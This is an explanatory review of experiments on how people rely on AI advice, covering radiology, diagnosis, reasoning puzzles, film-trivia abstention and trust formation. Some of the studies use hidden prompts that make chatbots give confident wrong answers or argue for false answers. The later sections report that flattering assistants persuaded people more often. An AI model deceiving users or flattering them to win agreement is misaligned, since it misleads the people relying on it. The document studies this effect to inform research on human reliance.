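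The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Among senior residents, the median rating fell from 5 for right estimates to 1 for wrong ones. Among junior residents, it fell only from 4 to 3. When the estimate was wrong, the juniors still chose the wrong next step more often than the right one, perhaps because they didn't know the subject well enough to resolve their doubts.

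The junior residents gave two answers for each case, and the number of errors they caught depends on which answer is counted. On malignant cases with wrong estimates, they chose the right category group 16 percent of the time but the right next step 48 percent of the time. The next step affects the patient more directly. Even with correct estimates, they put only 44 percent of malignant cases in the right group, so much of their low category score reflects inexperience rather than the AI.

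### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written patient cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically.

Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned half the doctors to receive unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors in both groups could also use conventional medical resources. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

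Three other doctors then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

A separate score covered only each doctor's first-choice diagnosis. According to the registry entry reproduced by MedPath, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a clinically reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none. On this score, doctors given error-free advice averaged 90.5 percent and those given flawed advice averaged 76.1 percent.

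On such a scale, a doctor can catch part of an error. One doctor might distrust the AI's diagnosis, choose a reasonable alternative and get half the points. Another might name the right disease but copy the AI's misreading of a test result into the explanation, which would lose points on the main score but not on this scale. Neither result can be counted simply as an error caught or an error missed.

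Because consulting the AI was optional, the trial measures the effect of offering doctors flawed advice. The effect on those who read the advice was probably larger. As in the mammogram experiment, the comparison group received good advice, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure the harm compared with having no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct ones helped.

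Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether training doctors to use AI protects them, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse. The trial is nonetheless sometimes taken to show that training offers no protection.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of two cues meant to help doctors decide which recommendations to doubt. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the cues, which were the model's accuracy on a benchmark test and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated each rating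 by averaging ratings from three language models of different families.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, although the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The rating for each case seems the more promising cue because it can help a doctor tell which recommendations to doubt, which the clerk in the expense-claims example mostly couldn't do. The trial can't confirm this because the same doctors received both cues.

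### Errors in a drafted message

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which primary-care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, a task with no single answer to accept or reject. Some of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed most of these errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged.

Suppose a draft tells a patient to take a tablet twice a day when the right dose is once a day. Nothing marks the sentence as wrong. A doctor who shortens the message might delete the sentence without realising it was wrong. Another might add a friendly greeting, correct a typo and leave the wrong dose in.

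The amount of editing is therefore easy to record but a poor measure of error-catching. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that researchers commonly used message length and edit distance, a count of how much the text changed. In live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. This may not mean they were more careful than participants in the simulation, because they could leave a poor draft unused, and their edits may have concerned tone or length more than facts.

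*For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, points out that omissions in AI-written records can be even harder to catch, because a clinician has to recognise what is absent. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But in simulations clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

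### Whether a warning helps

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes takes less effort than rating every recommendation. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments with a medical setting. The participants were students and people recruited online, who imagined being clinicians. They sorted pictures of tissue samples for an invented disease by judging whether each picture had more dark or light cells.

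A simulated AI gave recommendations on 60 samples and was wrong on 10. All its mistakes were on samples with a 60–40 split between the two colours. Vicente and Matute kept these samples out of the first ten trials because they too wanted to avoid a bad first impression of the AI. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. On the samples where the AI was wrong, the three groups made errors 13, 20 and 29 percent of the time, respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors is better than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. When they compared the groups in pairs, only the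 students told that 20 percent were wrong clearly did better than those told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Errors on the critical samples fell from about 30 percent to 17 percent. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Error rates were 32 percent for warned participants and 35 percent for the others.

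The weak result makes sense because most participants already knew the AI made errors. In the third experiment, more than four in five of those who used the AI reported noticing errors, whether or not they had read the warning. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true 16.7 percent. Such people learn little from a general warning, which doesn't identify the samples on which the AI is wrong.

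The warning may have helped more once the AI was off. Participants who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24 percent of the critical samples, while people who had never used it misclassified 6 percent, so the first group had apparently learned its mistake. Warned participants misclassified 15 percent, which was not clearly different from either group. This is weak evidence for a lasting benefit, and it comes from a colour-matching task that people learned in a few minutes. Doctors have years of training, and an on-screen warning may not change their habits.

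### From wrong suggestions to patient harm

The third experiment also included a group with no AI, which the mammogram experiment and the 2025 diagnosis trial lacked. This group misclassified only 4 percent of the samples on which the AI gave the others wrong recommendations. The wrong recommendations therefore raised the error rate on those samples by roughly 30 percentage points.

The effect was much smaller when averaged over all 60 samples. People made errors about 6 percent of the time with the AI and about 3 percent without it. The AI increased errors on only one sample in six, and on another kind of sample it reduced them from 13 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. People still did slightly worse overall with the AI, because they were already right 97 percent of the time without it and it was right only 83 percent of the time.

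Planting errors shows what happens when the AI is wrong, which is a *conditional* effect. The *net* effect of using an AI also includes the cases in which it is right, so it depends on how often the AI errs, as in the clerk's work with a better assistant. An AI whose errors do great harm can still be a net benefit if those errors are rare and its good suggestions help enough.

In an eye-tracking study of breast screening, ten readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that the median share of cancers readers found, among those the AI failed to mark, fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. Misses of this kind are called omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also spent less time looking at these cancers with the AI.

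If 100 women have cancer and an AI fails to mark 10 of the cancers, then by the study's figures readers would find about 7 of those 10 without the AI and 4 with it. If the AI's prompts helped readers find 10 more of the other 90 cancers, they would find 7 more cancers overall, but they would still miss 3 that they would have found without the AI.

A Swedish trial measured the net effect directly by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

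These results don't contradict the mammogram experiment. Radiologists in the trial may well have made some mistakes by following the AI, but the 80.5 percent includes those mistakes as well as the cancers the AI helped them find. Dratsch and colleagues made the simulated AI wrong on 30 percent of the test images to observe what happened, while the trial's system made errors at whatever rate they occurred in screening. Their experiment also scored exact BI-RADS categories, and two radiologists can disagree about a category but still both call a woman back for more tests.

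To estimate patient harm from the results of such an experiment, a hospital would need to know how often its own AI is wrong and how many of the resulting mistakes a second reader or a later test would correct. It would also need to know how the remaining mistakes affect patients, since a needless biopsy and a cancer found a year late cause very different amounts of harm.

The Swedish trial comes closer to measuring harm but doesn't settle the question either. Its percentages of cancers found are out of all cancers detected at screening or before the next one. Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Between screenings, another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

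AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, or ones that would never have caused illness (overdiagnosis). The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Its detection figures also do not show whether radiologists' unaided skill declines with long use of AI, a concern raised by a study of colonoscopy.

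The net benefit in screening also may not extend to diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors with access to it did not benefit from much of what it got right. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking matters. A radiologist can quickly look at a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation. Planting errors in the model's advice would not be enough to test it, because the doctors may have lost most by rejecting good advice.

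## A chatbot that gives wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

A doctor may miss an AI's mistake about a diagnosis because they don't know enough medicine to see it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that need almost no background knowledge and offered a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked through seven short puzzles. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, filing their hypotheses in advance.

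They adapted the puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. Here is an invented puzzle of the same type: a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much does the pen cost?

The pen costs 10 cents and the notebook $2.10. The tempting answer, 20 cents, is wrong because the notebook would then cost $2.20 and the two together $2.40. Checking that answer takes a single addition, which is easier than finding the correct one with a little algebra or some trial and error.

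Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles because many people know the originals. In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim*, Haigh (2016) found that over half of 142 online volunteers had already seen at least one of the originals.

The chatbot was ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model inside the survey page. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it. A hidden prompt made it answer the puzzle on the screen with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and a short justification. It behaved normally on any other subject. It gave wrong answers confidently, and no group got a hesitant version, so the experiments can't show how much the confident tone mattered.

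### What the wrong answers did

Shaw and Nave ran the first experiment with 359 people in a university laboratory. They randomly gave 238 of them access to the chatbot and had the other 121 work alone. Those working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong one.

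Unlike the mammogram experiment, this one had an unaided group, so it can measure both harm and benefit. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right answers raised it by about 25. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, participants with the chatbot scored about 51 percent, slightly more than those without it. The chatbot was wrong half the time but didn't reduce overall accuracy, because people working alone also got more than half of these puzzles wrong.

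After the puzzles, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident than the others. If the ratings are read as expected scores, people working alone already overestimated themselves by about 20 points, compared with about 26 for people with the chatbot.

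### Who asked for advice

Participants opened the chat on 54.4 percent of the puzzles where the chatbot's answer would be right and 52.8 percent of those where it would be wrong. After opening it, they followed right advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.

Shaw and Nave randomised who had a chatbot and whether its answers would be right, but participants chose whether to consult it. The 80 percent figure therefore describes only the puzzles on which participants consulted it. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot would have answered wrongly, participants followed the wrong answer on about 42 percent (52.8 percent × 79.8 percent). On nearly half, they never opened the chat, so they had no chatbot answer to accept or reject.

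Shaw states this condition when he gives the figure to Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. Constantin (2026) omits it from the summary in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, writing that people accept wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time.

The condition matters because people who open the chat may differ from people who don't. Participants who reported more trust in AI opened it more often and followed more of its wrong advice. So an office that shows an AI answer to everyone can't assume that 80 percent of its staff would accept a wrong one.

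Trust may also be partly a result of whether participants caught the chatbot's mistakes. They filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, and someone who had caught two mistakes might well have given the chatbot a lower rating. The link between high trust and following wrong advice therefore doesn't show that trust came first, although the title of Dolan's article implies that it did.

Many people give the planted answer unaided, so some of those who followed the wrong advice had probably already thought of that answer and would have given it anyway.

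The random assignment allows a rough estimate of how often the advice did change something. Suppose that having a chat window makes no difference to people who leave it closed. Then the whole loss of 14.3 points must come from the 52.8 percent of puzzles on which they opened it:

Loss when people asked = 14.3 ÷ 0.528 = about 27 percentage points

When people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they gave it as their own about 80 times in 100, but it made them lose a right answer only about 27 times in 100. In most of the other cases they would probably have been wrong anyway. By the same calculation, right advice raised their accuracy by about 46 points.

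### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot, except on one randomly placed puzzle that served as a baseline. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle and set no time limit for the rest. On the baseline puzzle, 46.9 percent of people without a time limit answered correctly, compared with 32.6 percent of those with one.

Participants with a time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than those without one (on 49.9 percent of puzzles, compared with 53.9), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. Both groups followed wrong advice about equally often (72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 without). The group with the limit followed right advice less often (67.4 percent, compared with 80.3), perhaps because some ran out of time to type a question and enter the answer.

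People scored higher with a chatbot that gave correct answers than without AI, whether or not they were under time pressure. But in the pooled data from all three experiments, time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points in both groups, which does not support Shaw and Nave's conclusion that an accurate AI buffers the effect of time pressure. The drop was smaller, from 80.0 to 71.3 percent, among participants who opened the chat at least twice, but participants chose how often to open it.

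The third experiment gave some participants a reason to be careful. Of 450 people online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice, after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
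| Rejected right advice, after opening the chat | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Correct on the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected more wrong advice and less right advice, so greater suspicion alone does not explain the change. Treating the first two rows as catch and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.3 without the bonus and feedback and 1.2 with them. The criterion changes much less, from 1.0 to 0.8.

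Participants with the bonus and feedback also did far better than the other group without any chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 points lower than without it, compared with about 12 points lower in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the bonus and feedback reduced the damage from wrong advice. Participants probably rejected more of it largely because they were solving more of the puzzles themselves.

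The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. The bonus gave people a reason to check the answers, and the feedback may also have taught them over several puzzles that this chatbot was often wrong.

### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person gives a tool a limited task, such as arithmetic on a calculator, but stays in charge of the problem. The distinction is about how people think, but Shaw and Nave infer it from the answers people gave.

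The researchers looked at every case in the three experiments in which someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the person followed the advice (73.2 percent of cases) and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly (19.7 percent). In the remaining 7.1 percent, the person rejected the advice but was still wrong.

This rule would group together people who reached their answers in different ways. Suppose one participant copies "20 cents" without reading the justification. Another works through the puzzle, reaches 20 cents and asks the chatbot to confirm it. A third tries to check the chatbot's answer but makes a mistake. All three count as surrender, although two did some reasoning. A fourth, who solves the puzzle and ignores the chatbot's answer, counts as offloading although she delegated nothing. Shaw and Nave did not collect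 first answers or record whether anyone checked, so they cannot tell these people apart.

Some of their evidence does point to a lack of scrutiny. Without the bonus and feedback, participants in the third experiment rejected wrong advice only slightly more often than right advice, a difference that could be due to chance. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw explains that a little checking would have exposed the wrong answers. Few participants can therefore have checked successfully, though some may have tried. But in the first experiment, participants rejected 20.2 percent of wrong advice and 7.3 percent of right advice, a clear difference, so at least some of them were examining what they read.

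It would be easier to tell who had relied on the chatbot if it sometimes gave an answer people would be unlikely to reach on their own, such as 35 cents for the pen. Anyone who submitted 35 cents would almost certainly have got it from the chatbot, but a researcher would still need to see their working to know whether they had thought about it first.

Accepting an answer without checking it can also be sensible. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave said on the call with The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Participants did not know about the hidden prompt or the error rate, so Hullman and colleagues' objection applies here too. People who had seen ChatGPT solve harder problems had good reason to expect a right answer. Even with the planted errors, someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50 percent,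 slightly more than people scored alone, with much less effort.

In *What does the CRT measure?*, Levy (2022) argues that poor scores on the original test may result from rational processes. A low score when the chatbot is wrong is therefore doubtful evidence that someone has stopped thinking. The experiments show convincingly that people's accuracy rises and falls with the chatbot's, but "surrender" also describes a state of mind, which the experiments did not measure.

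Other researchers have since applied the term to data that measure reasoning even less directly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned, and interprets this as a sign of surrender across a whole population. But students might learn less simply because they spend less time practising.

### When people can say "I don't know"

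Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, which leaves out "I don't know", a sensible response to a hard question. People who say they don't know may look the answer up or ask somebody, which people who give a wrong answer usually have no reason to do.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made abstention their main outcome. In five online experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. They counted blank responses, admissions of ignorance and random typing as abstentions, and hesitant guesses as answers.

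In the first experiment, participants could put each question to a live model, Step 3.5 Flash, which failed to respond to about one request in ten. The later experiments avoided this problem by using replies recorded in the first. In the fifth, a reply appeared automatically beside every question. The last three experiments also included groups who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining.

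| Experiment | Incentives | Abstained without AI | Abstained with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

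Abstentions fell by similar amounts whether people requested the advice or saw it automatically. Participants without incentives who had to request the advice did so on about nine questions in ten, which helps explain the similarity. Shaw and Nave's participants asked on only about half the puzzles, perhaps because people can solve a puzzle by reasoning, which doesn't help them recall a forgotten uniform.

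People with AI gave fewer right answers and also abstained less often. In the fourth experiment, people without AI or incentives were right on 27.8 percent of questions, abstained on 31.7 percent and were wrong on 40.5 percent. With AI, they were right on 10.5 percent, abstained on 1.7 percent and were wrong on 87.8 percent. The share of wrong answers rose by about 47 percentage points, as abstentions fell by 30 points and right answers by about 17.

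People with AI were also much more confident. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the third experiment, where the average without incentives was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI. Only 17 percent of answers without AI were abstentions in that experiment, far fewer than in the others, and the researchers suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged guessing.

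Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering after seeing a fluent reply, but the results would look the same if the threshold had not changed. For example, someone who answers whenever she feels at least 40 percent sure would abstain if she felt 30 percent sure alone, and answer if the AI's reply made her 76 percent sure. Evidence of a lower threshold would be people answering at levels of confidence at which they would otherwise have abstained. The researchers leave the mechanism open, and name trust in the AI and seeing less downside to committing to an answer as other possibilities.

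### Paying people to admit ignorance

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that incentives would make people abstain more, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no clear weakening in any of the three experiments that tested it.

The incentives themselves had little effect in the third experiment, where participants read the rule only once. In the fourth and fifth, participants saw a reminder with every question, and abstentions with AI rose by about 6 percentage points. In the fourth experiment, incentives also led people to ask for advice on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. Accuracy with AI rose by between 5 and 7 points across the three experiments.

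Most people with AI still answered when they would have earned more by abstaining. In the fourth experiment, people with AI and incentives answered 16.0 percent of questions correctly and 76.2 percent incorrectly, losing an average of about 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, and anyone who abstained on every question would have lost nothing.

These participants may still have understood the incentive. In the third experiment, people with both AI and incentives reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they believed an answer was that likely to be right, giving it was the better choice under the rule. Their mistake was believing the AI's reply, and a larger penalty might not have changed that belief.

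Extra effort can also help more on some tasks than on others. A person who thinks harder about the notebook and the pen can find the error, but she can't work out the colour of a uniform in a film she hasn't seen. She can abstain, guess or look it up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people consulted other sources, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from web searches.

### Questions selected because the AI fails

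How far accuracy fell depends heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers recorded 18 replies, three for each question. One clearly matches an answer they accepted as correct, and another matches in part, describing a white uniform with blue trim when the right answer is white and red. Someone who copied every reply would have scored between 6 and 11 percent. People who saw the replies automatically and had no incentives scored 7 percent.

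If the chatbot had given better answers, the same readiness to copy them would have raised scores. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The headline result in Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, therefore holds for one model on six questions chosen to make it fail. It does not measure how often AI advice makes people less accurate in ordinary use.

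Selecting questions this way does rule out the explanation that people abstained less because they had learned the right answer from the AI. They had mostly learned wrong answers, yet they were more willing to answer and more confident.

But Marcoccia and colleagues go further, arguing that the fall in abstentions "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". The tool was unreliable on these questions, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Their expectations presumably came from assistants they had used before, which may well have answered questions about films correctly.

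Almost every reply was wrong, so the experiments also have no useful false-alarm rate. They can't show whether people would accept right replies more readily than wrong ones, as Shaw and Nave's participants did in the first puzzle experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstentions would fall as far with an assistant that is usually right. If abstentions did fall that far, right answers would replace many of them, and the people who abstained least might score highest.

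## Whether trust follows an assistant's track record

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time for every participant, so the results can't show whether people would have relied more on a better one. Jones and colleagues varied the assistant's accuracy between groups, so that it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of its first four conversations with a participant. They then measured how much the participant still relied on it in a fifth conversation.

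Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). The researchers wanted hard questions, and when they tested these on 90 students, average accuracy was 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

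Participants then discussed five of the questions with the assistant for up to five minutes each and answered them again. A hidden prompt gave the model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) an answer to defend and allowed it to lie.

### Choosing questions by confidence

For the first four conversations, the researchers chose questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. An assistant that was always right therefore agreed with the participant's two right answers and argued against the two wrong ones, while an assistant that was always wrong did the reverse. Either way, the participant met two agreements and two disagreements.

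Without this balance, participants could have judged the assistant by how often it agreed with them. Someone who is sure of an answer can reasonably take disagreement as a sign that the assistant is wrong. Feedback is also more striking when people learn that the assistant was right about something they had been sure of and got wrong.

In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer. Switching to the assistant's answer counted as reliance, so the measure meets Schemmer and colleagues' requirement of an initial disagreement. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose a question on which the participant had little confidence, so that any persuasion would be easy to see. Confidence on that question averaged just over 20 out of 100. In the third, they chose the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and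 confidence averaged 95. It averaged 90 in the fourth.

### With and without feedback

The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the right answer after every conversation. The second had 128 students, who got no such feedback. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and to a conversation or a one-line hint that named an answer without giving a reason. The fourth had 386 adults recruited online. Of these, 263 made the decisions, all with feedback, and the rest acted as human advisers.

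The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer on the final question.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser had been right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
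| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Fourth, AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth, human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment gives the best evidence about feedback because it assigned feedback at random. People who received feedback followed the assistant that had always been right far more often than the one that had always been wrong. People who received none followed the one that had always been wrong slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance. Nobody earned money for accuracy, so the effect comes from the feedback itself, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants received both feedback and a bonus.

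The assistant was always wrong on the third experiment's final question, so two-thirds of the people with the reliable assistant and feedback gave up a right answer. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, this was hardly poor judgement, because they had just seen the assistant get four out of four questions right, including two they had confidently got wrong themselves. The experiment tests whether reliance follows the track record, and its final question is deliberately one where that record misleads.

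Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI assistants and lose it rather than gain it. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with an assistant that was always wrong adopted its answer 56 percent of the time in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 83 percent of the time in the first conversation, before it had any track record, so the rate had little room to rise.

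The third experiment doesn't fit this conclusion as well. Feedback reduced reliance on the bad assistant from 48 to 21 percent, but also raised reliance on the good one from 38 to 67 percent. People may gain trust as readily as they lose it when they start with a firm answer of their own and aren't already following nearly all the advice.

The first experiment had only 37 to 44 people per group, and its data don't clearly show whether people switched more or less often with the half-right assistant than with either of the others. The third had about 50 per group. By a rough calculation, the result without feedback is compatible with anything from a 30-point disadvantage for the good assistant to a 10-point advantage. In the second experiment, nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a difference between groups. Together, the two experiments make a large effect without feedback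 unlikely, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

### What people can infer unaided

People can sometimes recognise a good adviser without feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged hundreds of times which of two boxes contained more dots. Four recorded voices gave advice, two of them right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent. The more accurate advisers changed people's answers more, and this did not clearly depend on feedback.

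The advisers' mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own, so accurate advisers also agreed with participants more often. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser agreed with participants 80 percent of the time but was right only 60 percent of the time, and another had the opposite profile. Without feedback, people's trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Both influenced whether people changed their answers, but agreement mattered more. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) likewise found that people without information about a model's performance are influenced by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident.

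Jones and colleagues' participants failed to adjust their trust when they had no feedback and agreement gave them no information either. Whichever assistant they met, they saw two agreements and two disagreements, so they could tell which one they had only from the quality of its arguments, and even a very careful person might have struggled to do that. The finding therefore doesn't show that people adjust only when they get feedback.

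In ordinary use, people can usually learn more about an assistant from whether it agrees with them. An accountant whose assistant contradicts three tax rules she knows well has good reason to doubt it on a fourth, but only if she is right about the rules. Among the first 30 answers that Jones and colleagues collected from each participant, 45 percent of those given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the figure would be lower for most everyday knowledge. Still, someone who firmly believes something false will tend to trust an assistant that repeats it.

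### Arguing for the truth

People might also notice that arguments for wrong answers are worse. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 AI conversations in which the participant disagreed with the assistant and the assistant's past accuracy didn't determine whether it was right this time. People adopted the assistant's answer 81 percent of the time when it was right and 71 percent of the time when it was wrong.

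Nearly all of this advantage came from people who felt sure of their first answer. The researchers estimate it at about 1 percentage point for someone 50 percent confident in that answer and 17 points for someone 90 percent confident. Being confident mainly helped people whose first answer was already right. People often consult an assistant because they are unsure, and false arguments worked about as well as true ones on people who were unsure.

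People seem to adopt true answers more often than false ones only when they hear an argument. On the early questions in the third experiment, people without feedback adopted 81 percent of true answers and 48 percent of false ones after a conversation. With one-line hints, they adopted 25 percent of true answers and 32 percent of false ones.

The people who resisted false arguments early on did not become more suspicious of the assistant by the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, a user could reject several errors and still be no more careful with the next answer.

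Participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant. Few participants rated their expertise as advanced, so the expertise result is weak evidence about specialists such as the radiologists discussed earlier.

### Flattery

Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label what happened in 3,563 conversations, after two of them had labelled a smaller set by hand to check its labels. When the participant disagreed with the AI assistant, the odds of a switch were about 1.5 times as high if the assistant complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning.

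An assistant may also compliment people because they have begun to agree, which would produce the same link. Similarly, phrases such as "I see why you'd think that" went with *failed* persuasion, perhaps because the assistant used them when people resisted. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the assistant's opening message and accounted for what the participant had written first. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when that opening message contained flattery.

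That strengthens the case but doesn't settle it, because nobody randomly assigned the compliments. Flattery also can't explain most of the assistants' success. GPT-5 was very persuasive in the fourth experiment, yet on comparable questions it flattered people in only 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5.

### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83 percent of the time after talking to GPT-5 and 65 percent after talking to a person. Both figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. The gap was wider in first conversations that began with a disagreement, with 83 percent for GPT-5 and 50 percent for human advisers.

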